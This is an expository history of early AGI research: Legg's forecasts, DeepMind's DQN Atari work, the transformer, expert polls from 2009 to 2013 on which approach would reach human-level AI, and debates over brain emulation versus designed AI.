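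### What Legg contributed

Hassabis and Shane Legg had both been at the Gatsby Unit, a centre for theoretical neuroscience at University College London. They founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman later in 2010. In a conversation published by McDowell (2026), Hassabis recalls telling British investors that the plan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Investors were "quite confused". The founders had a couple of million dollars and took no salaries.

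Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across many different tasks. By this definition, an excellent chess program is not very intelligent, and progress towards AGI means improving one agent's performance across many tasks. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, suits this aim because a reward can express almost any goal. Legg's theory assumed unlimited computing power, so DeepMind needed a practical way to deal with complicated inputs such as images. Deep networks could find patterns in the images, and reinforcement learning could use those patterns to choose actions.

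Neuroscience also encouraged Legg to use reinforcement learning. In his blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009), he wrote that many people had told him reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI. He pointed out that the brain appears to use a form of it called temporal difference learning, in which an agent improves each prediction of future reward by comparing it with a slightly later prediction. He considered this a good hint for people choosing among possible designs, though not proof of how an AGI must work.

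Video games were a convenient place to test a general agent. They have clear scores, an agent can play them thousands of times without harming anyone, and people design them to be challenging in different ways.

### Legg's forecasts

Legg had predicted since 1999 that roughly human-level AGI would arrive in about 2025. In the 2009 post he turned this into a probability distribution, with 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the mean. He gave a 90 percent chance that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. The mean was later than the most likely year because AGI could arrive much later than 2025 but not much earlier.

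His argument began with computing power. He expected the fastest supercomputers to reach an exaflop by 2020, and noted that an ordinary computer with two good graphics cards could already perform about 10¹³ operations per second. He concluded that hardware was unlikely to hold AGI back and that the main problem was finding the right algorithms. The first machine to pass an exaflop on the standard test did so in 2022, two years later than he had expected.

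The case for the algorithms was weaker. Legg expected researchers to understand reinforcement learning in the brain within ten years, but he could not say how much real progress they were making on the cortex. Carl Shulman, who studied AI forecasts, replied that to justify such a narrow range, Legg needed to explain why other well-informed people, such as the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, disagreed. Legg answered that few people followed both neuroscience and the growth of computing, and that those he had asked gave similar estimates, though he conceded that they were probably an unrepresentative group.

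In 2011 he gave a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50 percent by 2028 and 90 percent by 2050, assuming no catastrophe interrupted progress. His median estimate had barely changed, but he now allowed for a much later arrival. At the end of that year he also predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, all essentially learned. DeepMind's Gato came close to this description in 2022, about two and a half years late. It was a single network that could play Atari games, describe images, hold simple conversations and control a robot arm.

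Legg has hardly changed the date since. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he now applies it to minimal AGI, an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects a system that covers the full range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, to follow three to six years later.

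### The Atari system

DeepMind's first attempts at video games went badly. Hassabis recalls that for months the system could not win a single point at Pong, and he wondered whether the company had started ten or twenty years too early. Earlier research gave good reason for doubt. TD-Gammon had reached a superhuman level at backgammon in the early 1990s by training a small neural network on rewards, but similar attempts at chess and Go were less successful. Researchers had also shown that combining neural networks with learning from rewards could make the network's estimates grow without limit.

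*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes the system that eventually worked, the deep Q-network (DQN). It received the last four frames of the game, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and the changes in the score. It was given a list of possible actions but not told what they did. For each action a in situation s, a convolutional network estimated Q(s, a), the total future reward the agent could expect if it took that action and then played as well as possible. Later rewards counted slightly less than earlier ones.

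The network improved these estimates by comparing them with what happened next:

target = r + γ × (the highest Q in the next situation)

Here r is the immediate reward, and γ, a number below 1, reduces the value of later rewards. Suppose the network gives "move left" a value of 5. The agent moves left and earns 1 point, and the best action in the new situation has an estimated value of 6. If γ is 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. The squared error is (6.4 − 5)², or 1.96, and backpropagation adjusts the weights to reduce it. Over many updates, the value of a reward spreads back to the earlier actions that made it possible.

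Learning from frames in the order they appear causes problems, because successive frames are very similar and the agent's current habits determine what it sees next. If it starts moving left, most of its new training examples come from the left side of the screen. DQN therefore stored the last million frames of experience and trained on random samples from them. This technique, called experience replay, resembles how the hippocampus replays recent events, but Mnih and colleagues took it from a 1993 report on robot learning. DQN chose its actions at random at first, and later did so 10 percent of the time, so that it kept trying alternatives.

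The researchers trained a separate network for each of seven games, all with the same design. The settings were also the same, except that the agent saw every third frame of Space Invaders instead of every fourth, because the game's blinking lasers were invisible at the longer interval. The table compares DQN's average scores with those of random play, the better of two earlier learning methods, and an expert human player who had played each game for about two hours.

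| Game | Random | Earlier method | DQN | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat both earlier methods on every game, although the designers of those methods had given them useful information about the colours and backgrounds. An evolutionary method did better on Space Invaders, but it relied on finding one fixed sequence of moves that exploited the game. DQN also beat the human player on Breakout, Enduro and Pong. Mnih and colleagues called its performance on Beam Rider close to human, though its average was only 55 percent of the human score. On the remaining three games it reached between 6 and 16 percent of the human score,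 which they attributed to those games requiring strategies that extend over a long time.

The Atari games came from the Arcade Learning Environment, a platform for testing general agents. Joel Veness had helped to build it after his work on MC-AIXI-CTW, an agent whose developers had not expected it to handle images. DQN learned from images of the screen, which removed a serious obstacle to applying Legg and Hutter's idea of a general agent.

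DQN was still far from general. Each network learned a single game from scratch, using 10 million frames, or at least 46 hours of play at normal speed. In 2011 Legg had suggested that one sign AGI was close would be a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from sights and sounds and transfer its understanding from one to another. DQN made progress on learning a range of games but did not address transfer between them.

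DeepMind later extended the system to 49 games. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that it passed human level on 29 of them, though the researchers counted 75 percent of a professional tester's score as human level. The system made almost no progress on Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must make a long series of correct moves before earning any points. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes a 2020 system that succeeded on 57 games, using an additional controller to adjust how it learned in each one.

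### A module for perception

AGI researchers of the time tended to see deep learning as one part of a larger system. Legg, who was more optimistic than most, guessed in 2009 that deep belief networks and several related methods would become good enough within ten years to "fill the role of cortex within an AGI", with reinforcement learning and other mechanisms supplying the rest. Goertzel similarly planned to use DeSTIN for vision in OpenCog. Their views are hard to trace in academic papers, partly because, as Legg noted, most AGI researchers he knew avoided mentioning AGI in print for fear that colleagues would take them for cranks.

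Gary Marcus stated the main objections to deep learning in the *New Yorker* in November 2012, soon after AlexNet's victory. He argued that deep networks had no obvious way to perform logical inference or represent causes, such as the relation between a disease and its symptoms, and would have trouble with abstract ideas such as "sibling". He accepted that they were a real advance in recognising patterns, but thought that an intelligent machine would need to combine them with other techniques. Hassabis raised much the same problem when he asked how a machine could learn what a city is.

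The results of 2012 and 2013 were consistent with this view. One unit in Google's network responded to cat faces, but there was no sign that it encoded the facts that cats are animals or that they eat. AlexNet could name an object in a photograph but not explain what it was for, and DQN did worst on games that required planning. Supporters of deep learning could reply that experts had also thought vision needed hand-designed features until AlexNet learned better ones, so reasoning might be learnable too. In 2013 this was only an analogy, because no one had yet trained a network that reasoned well about a wide range of subjects.

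### Google and the transformer

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, reportedly for about £400 million. The founders no longer had to raise money for a project with no clear product, and they gained access to far more computing power than a startup could afford. DeepMind used that computing power for AlphaGo, which combined deep networks, reinforcement learning and search, and beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

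The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, came from other researchers at Google. Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues published it in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation. A recurrent network has to fit everything it has read into its hidden state, but a transformer compares every word directly with the others and calculates how much information to take from each. This process is called attention. In Lenat's sentence about the police and the demonstrators, attention lets the network connect "they" directly to "police", however many words separate them.

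Transformers also suit graphics processors, which can work on all the words of a text at once during training instead of one after another. Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger model in three and a half days on eight graphics processors, and it translated from English to German better than any earlier system. In 2018 OpenAI, which Sutskever had co-founded, trained a transformer to predict the next piece of text in thousands of books and named the model GPT.

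## What experts expected between 2009 and 2013

In 2009, 2011 and 2012–2013, pollsters asked people how machines would reach human-level intelligence. Most of the older programmes were still serious competitors at the time. None of the three polls included a network that learns by predicting text among the options. OpenAI trained GPT, which learns this way, five years after the last poll.

### AGI-09: a majority for combined methods

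In March 2009, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 people at the AGI-09 conference. According to *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), eleven were academics, including six PhD students. Most of the others did research at companies or independent organisations, and one was a patent attorney.

One question concerned the kind of software the first AGIs would use. *AGI-09 Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, lists eight choices. Seven were specific techniques: neural networks, evolutionary learning, probability theory, logic that handles uncertainty, nonlinear dynamical systems, mathematical theory and a large store of hand-coded knowledge. The eighth was an integrative design. No technique had strong support from more than a few people, though probability theory had the most. *How long until human-level AI?*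 (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports that a majority favoured an integrative approach. A few respondents were very confident that robotics would lead to AGI fairly soon, while the rest thought robotics was probably unnecessary.

The majority for an integrative design is limited evidence of what experts expected, because such a design can include all seven of the other choices, and people could choose it without deciding which techniques mattered. Ben Goertzel was also polling his own community about an approach he favoured.

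The respondents doubted that money would help much. Assuming funding of $100 billion a year moved their predicted dates by only a few years. Many thought that AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few capable researchers, and several preferred modest grants for many groups over a single crash programme. Their doubt partly reflected their views on technology, because money matters more to an approach that improves with larger networks and more data. Language models later improved in this way, so the respondents probably underestimated what funding could do.

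### Oxford, January 2011: an even split over the brain

On 16 January 2011, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom handed out a questionnaire at a conference on machine intelligence run by their institute in Oxford. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, report that they collected 35 forms, a response rate of about 41 percent. They asked how similar the first human-level machine would be to the human brain, and 32 people answered:

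- 8 chose "extremely close to biology", meaning whole brain emulation.
- 12 chose "substantially inspired by biology".
- 12 chose "completely artificial", with the explanation that such a machine would be related to a brain as planes are to birds.

If opinion were evenly divided, each answer would get 32/3, or about 10.7, votes on average. A standard measure of how far the results depart from this is

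(8 − 10.7)²/10.7 + (12 − 10.7)²/10.7 + (12 − 10.7)²/10.7 ≈ 1.0

Chance alone would produce a value at least this large about 60 percent of the time, so the poll does not identify a favourite.

The answers can also be summarised in two quite different ways, because 20 of the 32 respondents expected the brain to serve as a model in some way, but 24 expected people to design the machine instead of copying a brain. It is unclear which answer covers deep learning. Neural networks are partly based on the brain, but backpropagation is not, so a respondent who expected neural networks to succeed could reasonably have chosen either the second or the third answer.

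Sandberg and Bostrom also asked respondents to name a milestone that would mean human-level machines were less than five years away. Eight of the 24 answers they list mention emulating a brain, usually a mouse's, dog's or monkey's. The conference's hosts had published the emulation roadmap three years earlier, and the event probably attracted more people interested in emulation than an ordinary AI meeting would have.

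### Müller and Bostrom's list of approaches

The philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom ran the largest of the three polls, which they reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They invited 549 people between November 2012 and May 2013 and received 170 responses. They asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they defined as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents saw a list of research approaches and could tick as many as they thought "might contribute the most to the development of such HLMI".

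| Option | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Computational neuroscience, as a source of algorithms | 42.0% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Embodied systems | 34.9% |
| Methods completely unknown at the time | 32.5% |
| Evolutionary methods | 29.0% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
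| Unlisted methods that at least one researcher already knew | 23.7% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| Algorithmic complexity theory (the field behind AIXI) | 20.7% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |
| Swarm intelligence (many simple agents acting together) | 13.6% |
| Robotics | 4.1% |
| Bayesian nets | 2.6% |

Müller and Bostrom gave the ranking little weight, calling the options an "eclectic mix" and writing that the particular choices were not of much significance. They included the question mainly to make people think about what HLMI would involve before giving a date. They also wanted to know whether supporters of some approaches expected HLMI sooner than others, and found no relevant correlation.

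The wording of the options probably had a large effect on the results. "Embodied systems" got 34.9 percent and "Robotics" 4.1 percent, although most embodied AI systems are robots. Bayesian nets, a standard way for programs to reason with probabilities, came last, although probability theory had been the most popular single technique at AGI-09. Respondents seem to have preferred broad labels to specific ones, which may also have helped cognitive science, a whole discipline, come first.

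The list also mixes methods with the resources they use. Someone impressed by AlexNet might have ticked neural networks, hardware and datasets, and the published percentages do not show how many people ticked all three. Reinforcement learning had no box. In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, a collection of respondents' remarks, one person complains that the list should have had a box for machine learning in general instead of neural networks. Another wanted an option that combined logic, swarms and evolution.

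### Why "might contribute" is not "will come first"

The percentages in the table add up to 473.5, so the average respondent ticked between four and five boxes. A tick therefore did not mean that the respondent expected that approach to be the one that produced AGI. Faster hardware is the clearest example, since it could help almost every programme but cannot produce AGI without some method to run on it.

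A researcher might also have ticked emulation because detailed brain scans could reveal useful algorithms, while expecting engineers to reach HLMI long before anyone copied a whole brain. Another might have ticked only neural networks, thinking they would almost certainly succeed. Both answers count equally in the table. To compare the approaches' chances, Müller and Bostrom would have had to ask respondents to divide 100 percent among them, as they did when asking whether HLMI would be good or bad for humanity.

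Some respondents evidently did not take the options literally. About 30 people ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". But only 7 said the probability of HLMI would never reach 50 percent, so most of the 30 must have either given a year or skipped that question.

### Who answered

Müller and Bostrom's four groups differed greatly in size and response rate.

| Group | Responses | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI |
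|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 |
| Participants in two AGI conferences in Oxford, December 2012 | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 |

AGI conference participants supplied 42 percent of the responses, although they were a small minority among AI researchers. This matters most for emulation, which 46 percent of them ticked, compared with none of the 29 most-cited authors. If those authors had favoured emulation as often as the whole sample did, the chance that none would tick it would be 0.71²⁹, or about 1 in 20,000, so the disagreement was almost certainly real. About two thirds of emulation's support came from the AGI group, and without that group its share would fall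 from 29 percent to about 16 percent. Müller and Bostrom found no other significant difference between the groups' choices, so the most-cited authors do not appear to have been much more confident in neural networks than everyone else.

The overall response rate of 31 percent is not unusually low for this kind of poll. AI Impacts reports rates of 17 and 15 percent for two larger surveys of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023. Selection bias is a more serious problem, because people who found the subject foolish had little reason to answer. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time.

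To find out what other non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom wrote personally to 28 of them and got three answers. The two answers from the most-cited authors gave earlier dates than that group's average, which is slight evidence against the worry that the majority who did not respond expected HLMI much later. But people who answer a second request may differ from those who ignore it.

A vote at a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth project suggests that forecasts depend heavily on who is asked. Most participants were academic AI researchers who did not work on AGI. Asked when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence, 41 percent said in more than 50 years and another 41 percent said never. The later polls found far less scepticism, though the 2006 question set a higher standard than HLMI, which may explain part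 of the difference.

The three later polls were not independent of one another either. Bostrom helped run two of them, and Müller and Bostrom note a significant overlap between the people questioned in 2009 and 2011. Sandberg wrote on his blog that the Oxford poll "doesn't prove anything in particular" (*When will we get our robot overlords?*, Anders3, 2011). He thought its agreement with earlier polls showed that people who answer such surveys tend to have a similar mental model.

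### The expected dates

All three groups of pollsters asked in what year the chance of success would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The table gives the median answers.

| Poll | What the machine had to do | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 | Pass as a person in conversation | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Oxford, 2011 | Substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
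| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | Do most professions as well as a typical person | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The Oxford group gave later dates, but its definition was also the hardest to meet, requiring scientific creativity and social skills. Individual answers varied widely around the medians. At Oxford, the years given for a 50 percent chance of human-level machines ranged from 2030 to 3050, and two people thought such machines were impossible. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the mean year for a 50 percent chance was 2081, four decades after the median, because a few respondents chose very distant years.

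At AGI-09, respondents also disagreed about the order in which machines would pass different tests. One suggested that advances in language processing might allow a program to pass a third-grade school exam without being as intelligent as a third-grader. The same problem now arises when people judge language models by their exam results.

### The Watson forecast

Most of these predictions were too distant to check soon, but the Oxford group also made a short-term one. Sandberg and Bostrom asked how likely Watson was to win its *Jeopardy!* match, which was due for broadcast a month later. The median answer was 64.5 percent, and answers ranged from 30 to 90 percent. IBM had recorded the match two days before the poll and was keeping the result secret.

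Respondents could have known something about Watson's ability, because the Associated Press (2011) reported on 13 January that it had beaten the same two champions in a short practice round. The report added that IBM would not disclose how Watson had done against other former contestants. TV Insider's *On ‘Jeopardy!’ 15 Years Ago, IBM’s Supercomputer Watson Beat Ken Jennings* puts its success rate against former champions at about 65 percent, almost exactly the group's median. The group therefore correctly favoured Watson and was not overconfident.

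One way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens, so that lower scores are better. The median forecast scores (1 − 0.645)², or about 0.13, compared with 0.25 for an answer of 50 percent and 0.01 for the most confident respondent, who answered 90 percent. The group did better than a coin toss but had not recognised how strong Watson was. Philosophers had a median of 50 percent and people from general academia and business 70 percent, but the differences between fields were not statistically significant, so specialists in AI showed no clear advantage.

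A single result is weak evidence of anyone's judgement, and this question was much easier than the others. Watson was a finished system with a fixed task, and it had already been demonstrated in public. A person could sensibly predict its victory without having any idea whether emulation would arrive before a cognitive architecture became generally intelligent.

### What a reader in 2013 could have inferred

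At the end of 2013, these polls suggested that no approach was the clear favourite. Even though respondents could choose as many options as they liked, no option reached 50 percent. The polls also suggested that the most prominent AI researchers gave emulation little weight. The 32.5 percent who chose completely unknown methods were a good reason not to assume that the eventual winner was already among the existing programmes.

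Cognitive science led neural networks by about 14 people in a sample that did not represent the field, which is too little evidence to conclude that it was ahead. The ticks also cannot be converted into probabilities. Dividing each share by the total of 473.5 percent gives about 10 percent for cognitive science, 8 percent for neural networks and 8 percent for faster hardware, but faster hardware is not a competing design, and neural networks need hardware to run.

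The polls were also poorly suited to showing changes of opinion. AlexNet won the ImageNet contest only weeks before Müller and Bostrom sent their first invitations, and nobody had asked the same people the same question earlier. More recent projects, such as the panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, repeat some questions to track such changes. In 2013, the ImageNet results were a better guide than the experts' votes to whether neural networks were gaining on their rivals.

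## The arguments about which approach would succeed first

Expert polls recorded votes but not reasons. Between about 2005 and 2014, researchers and philosophers published arguments about which approach would succeed first. Some were about whether copying a brain would work sooner than designing an intelligent system. Others were about what designers would need, such as faster computers, a single principle or a combination of many methods.

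### The tortoise and the hare

Advocates of emulation admitted that it would be slow, but thought its progress would be easier to predict. They argued as follows:

- A working brain already exists, so engineers can succeed by copying it accurately, even if nobody understands intelligence.
- Copying depends on microscopes, computers and models of neurons, which were all improving at rates that researchers could measure.
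- Nobody knows what a designed AI needs, so nobody can say how much of the work remains.
- Researchers can therefore put a rough limit on how long emulation will take, while designed AI might arrive very early or very late.

Sandberg and Bostrom built their roadmap on this reasoning. Oxford Martin School's *Workshop* (2007) announced the meeting that led to the roadmap. It describes emulation as a formidable problem, but one with a well-defined goal that seemed achievable by extrapolating existing technology. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) agreed in 2012 that emulation might be largely a matter of engineering. In slides for a 2013 AI conference, Sandberg called emulation the tortoise and AI the hare. He thought progress was inherently unpredictable in fields that depend on new ideas, and noted that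 amateurs had predicted AI about as well as experts.

The most predictable approach will not necessarily succeed first. In his short essay *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) thought brain-inspired approaches were more certain to succeed eventually, because researchers can take the brain apart piece by piece, but he added that an unnatural or hybrid approach might well succeed sooner. Goertzel (2007) expected the route through neuroscience to take until around 2040, and thought computer science could produce a powerful AGI by 2020 if somebody funded a concerted effort. He said his own Novamente system might do it in five years, though it was only about 40 percent complete and had three full-time staff. He conceded that his route was riskier, since "maybe we're not smart enough", but it did not have to wait for anyone to map the brain.

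The argument is weakest where it claims that emulation needs no new theory. Researchers still have to infer from a dead brain how its living cells behaved, and nobody can predict progress on that problem from the price of computers. Even if every necessary technology were improving steadily, the trend would give only the latest likely date for emulation, because a discovery that most biological detail is irrelevant could bring it much earlier.

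Emulation has been less predictable than its advocates hoped. Computers improved roughly as the roadmap required, but there is still no validated emulation of the worm C. elegans. The claim that designed AI would progress erratically has held up better. Goertzel's predicted date for AGI passed without one, and then language models improved faster than most forecasters had expected.

### Hanson's case for emulations first

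Robin Hanson, an economist who had worked on AI at Lockheed and NASA from 1985 to 1993, thought that designed AI would be slow enough for emulation to overtake it. His argument has four premises:

1. Experts with twenty years in a subfield of AI typically say that it has come 5 to 10 percent of the way to human ability in that time, without speeding up.
2. At that rate, a typical subfield needs between 20/0.10 = 200 and 20/0.05 = 400 years to cover the whole distance.
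3. A machine with general intelligence probably needs human-level ability in most subfields.
4. Emulation needs only cheap computers, sufficiently detailed brain scans and models of every kind of brain cell, and will probably have all three within about a century.

It follows that emulations will probably arrive first. Hanson explained their advantage with an analogy in Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*. To run an old program on a new computer, an engineer can either guess how the program works and write a new version, or make the new computer imitate the old one. With imitation, the program will run without anyone understanding it.

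Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, began with his own field, reasoning with probabilities, after attending its 2012 conference. He then put the same question to experts he met over the next five years, including these:

| Expert | Subfield | Progress towards human ability in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None |
| Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None |
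| Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Less than 1% | Not given |
| Claire Cardie | Language processing | 20% | Not given |
| Boi Faltings | Solving constraint problems | Already past human ability | Not given |
| Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Less than 1% | Faster |
| Timothy Meese | Early vision in people | 5% | Slower |
| Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last five years |

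Hanson asked experts about each field as people had defined it twenty years earlier. This was sensible, because researchers can otherwise make any field look successful by redefining it around the problems they have solved. But he asked only experts he happened to meet, and the results depend heavily on who answers.

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied the same method to a larger survey from 2016. Hanson's sample implied a wait of 372 years, while the full larger sample implied 36. In the larger survey, the answers of respondents with at least twenty years in their subfield implied 142 years, and the answers of those who assessed deep learning or machine learning as a whole implied 32. In the same survey, 67 percent also said that progress was accelerating, which makes it hard to justify extending a constant rate for centuries.

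The extrapolation is also difficult to reconcile with the growth of computing. The computing power available for AI rose roughly a thousandfold in the two decades before Hanson's survey. If progress continued "at the same rate" for 372 years, and that rate depended on computing power growing as before, the total increase would be

1,000^(372/20) ≈ 10⁵⁶

No physical computer could provide this, and evolution needed far less to produce people. Someone could answer that AI is held back by a lack of ideas, not computing power. But if computing power matters much, experts' percentage estimates are a poor basis for linear extrapolation. An investment that grows by 10 percent a year takes only 24 years to go from a tenth of its target to the full amount, even if it took centuries to reach that tenth.

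Another difficulty with Hanson's comparison is that he asked AI researchers how slowly their fields were moving but did not ask the people who would have to build an emulation. Meese, whose answer appears in the table, studies human vision, so his report of slow and slowing progress may be a better reason to doubt that neuroscience will soon be ready for emulation than to doubt AI.

The forecast of slow progress in AI has proved inaccurate. The most impressive demonstration Hanson saw in 2012 was a program that described short videos. Judges found only 26.7 percent of its sentences true and 7.9 percent relevant to the main event. Neural networks now describe ordinary videos well enough for everyday use. Two of the three most optimistic signs in his table came from language researchers, and the largest advances followed in language. Robotic grasping has improved less. In AI Impacts' *Conversation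 with Robin Hanson*, he still thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

### Brain-inspired AI before a complete copy

Bostrom and the participants in a workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, doubted that emulation would arrive first even if neuroscience advanced quickly. Researchers trying to emulate a brain will learn a lot about how its circuits work. Engineers can use that knowledge before anyone has scanned a whole brain, and they don't need a particular person's memories or a computer powerful enough to simulate every synapse. Emulation research would therefore probably produce neuromorphic AI first, a designed system that borrows the brain's main principles.

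This conclusion does not follow if the knowledge needed to design a brain-like machine comes last. Eth (2017) explains in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* that neuromorphic AI requires more conceptual understanding than emulation does, while emulation requires more knowledge of details and more computing power. A single neuron explains little about intelligence, so laboratories might learn to scan a brain and measure each type of cell without learning how the cells produce thought. They might then be able to run an emulation without being able to design a brain-like machine.

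Bostrom's side can answer that researchers do not have to arrange the neurons themselves, because the brain provides a working arrangement. Some of its regions are much simpler than the whole, so engineers could imitate those long before completing an emulation. But they would have to know which details to keep, and Connell and Livingston (2007) warn in *Four Paths to AI*, a paper for the first AGI conference, that this is hard to tell without a theory of the thing being copied. Aircraft, for example, turned out not to need feathers or flapping wings.

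Designed AI is now far ahead of emulation, as Bostrom expected, but most of its progress came from outside neuroscience. DeepMind took some ideas from neuroscience, and early studies of vision helped inspire convolutional networks. Connectomes and detailed brain simulations such as Blue Brain contributed almost nothing to language models.

### Intelligence as a product of evolution

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers gave an argument that does not depend on any particular design. Evolution produced human intelligence through a mechanical process, without planning or understanding, so human engineers, who can plan, should be able to do it too, and probably much faster. Chalmers concluded that they will build an intelligent machine unless there is a catastrophe or they decide to stop. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar point in the 1970s, comparing AI with flight. Birds, bats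 and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before anyone built an aeroplane.

Carl Shulman and Bostrom replied in 2012 that evolution might have produced intelligence only through extraordinary luck. Only intelligent beings can ask how intelligence arose, so they will always find that it arose on their own planet, however rarely this happens elsewhere. This bias is called an observation selection effect.

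An example shows why the effect is hard to correct for. Suppose the universe contains 10²⁰ suitable planets, and two hypotheses seem equally likely at first. On the "easy" hypothesis, intelligence evolves on one planet in a thousand, or about 10¹⁷ planets. On the "hard" hypothesis, it evolves on one in 10¹⁵, or about 100,000 planets. Under both hypotheses, every observer lives on a planet where intelligence evolved.

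One way to reason is to treat oneself as a random member of whatever observers exist. Finding oneself on an inhabited planet is then certain on both hypotheses, so the odds stay even. Another way is to count one's own existence as evidence that there are many observers. The odds then shift by 10¹⁷/10⁵, or a trillion to one, in favour of the easy hypothesis. Philosophers still dispute which rule to use. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, describes the validity of such inferences as contentious and connects them with the Sleeping Beauty problem, a well-known puzzle about probability.

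Shulman and Bostrom also looked for evidence less distorted by the selection effect. Octopuses and crows evolved considerable problem-solving ability separately from the mammals that led to people, and people could have evolved and asked the question even if neither had. Their abilities therefore suggest that, once simple nervous systems existed, evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce fairly clever animals. They are much weaker evidence about how much luck it took to produce simple nervous systems, or to get from clever animals to people.

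Even if evolution was not lucky, imitating it directly would take an enormous amount of computation. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that about 10²⁵ neurons are alive at any time, most of them in insects and other small animals. A very simple model of a neuron takes about a thousand operations per second. To compress a billion years of evolution into one year, a computer would need

10²⁵ neurons × 10³ operations per second × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations per second

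An exaflop machine is too slow by a factor of 10¹⁹. Engineers could avoid much of this work, since evolution was not directed at intelligence and most selection acted on other traits, but nobody knows how much.

Chalmers's argument makes it plausible that people could design an AGI, but it does not favour one design, such as a neural network, over another, such as Soar. Language models learned from text written by people who were already intelligent, so they avoided most of the problem that evolution solved. Their abilities show that machines can acquire many human skills, but do not show whether evolution was lucky to produce intelligence.

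### Faster computers and missing theories

Moravec and Kurzweil thought that the software would follow once researchers had computers as powerful as a brain. Moravec estimated the necessary speed in the late 1990s from the retina, whose work engineers understood fairly well. It processes about ten images a second, each with a million points, and a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to do the same work at each point:

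10 × 1,000,000 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take around 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Moravec expected cheap computers to reach this speed in the 2020s. He thought many researchers would then be able to experiment at a realistic scale, and somebody would find a program that worked. Eth argues that faster hardware helps software because it lets people test algorithms more quickly and makes computationally intensive methods such as evolutionary search practical.

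Kurzweil also relied on brain science. According to the Foresight Institute's *More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit*, he argued that it was advancing so fast that people would eventually know how the brain works and have the computing power to emulate it. His argument depends less on luck than Moravec's because it includes a source for the software, but it also depends on the slow science that Goertzel did not want to wait for.

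Connell and Livingston saw this trust in hardware as one case of a broader habit they called "Just add more X!", where X might be speed, facts or experience. They admitted it had worked for Deep Blue, which owed most of its strength to searching many moves ahead. But they thought it could also rest on unreasoned faith, and compared it with the leap from Galvani's electrified frog legs to Mary Shelley's idea that lightning could bring a body to life. They wanted supporters to predict how much X each task would need, and to find out whether performance would level off before it became useful.

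Goertzel and many of the AGI-09 respondents sided with theory. Izhikevich's brain-sized simulation of 2005 was good evidence for their view, because a faster computer would have run it sooner but would not have supplied the right connections between neurons.

Moravec's argument has held up better than these critics' objections. AlexNet succeeded by running a training method from the 1980s on hardware that was not available then. High-end gaming cards reached about 10¹⁴ operations per second in the early 2020s, as Moravec had forecast, but he had estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, not to train one. Training GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations, which would have taken a single machine of that speed nearly a century. Researchers also needed new network designs and large collections of text, but not the complete theory of intelligence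 that many of Moravec's critics had thought essential.

### One principle or many parts

AI designers also disagreed about how complicated AI had to be. Hutter and Hawkins each looked for a single principle that would let a machine learn everything else, while Goertzel expected a practical AGI to need several methods that help each other.

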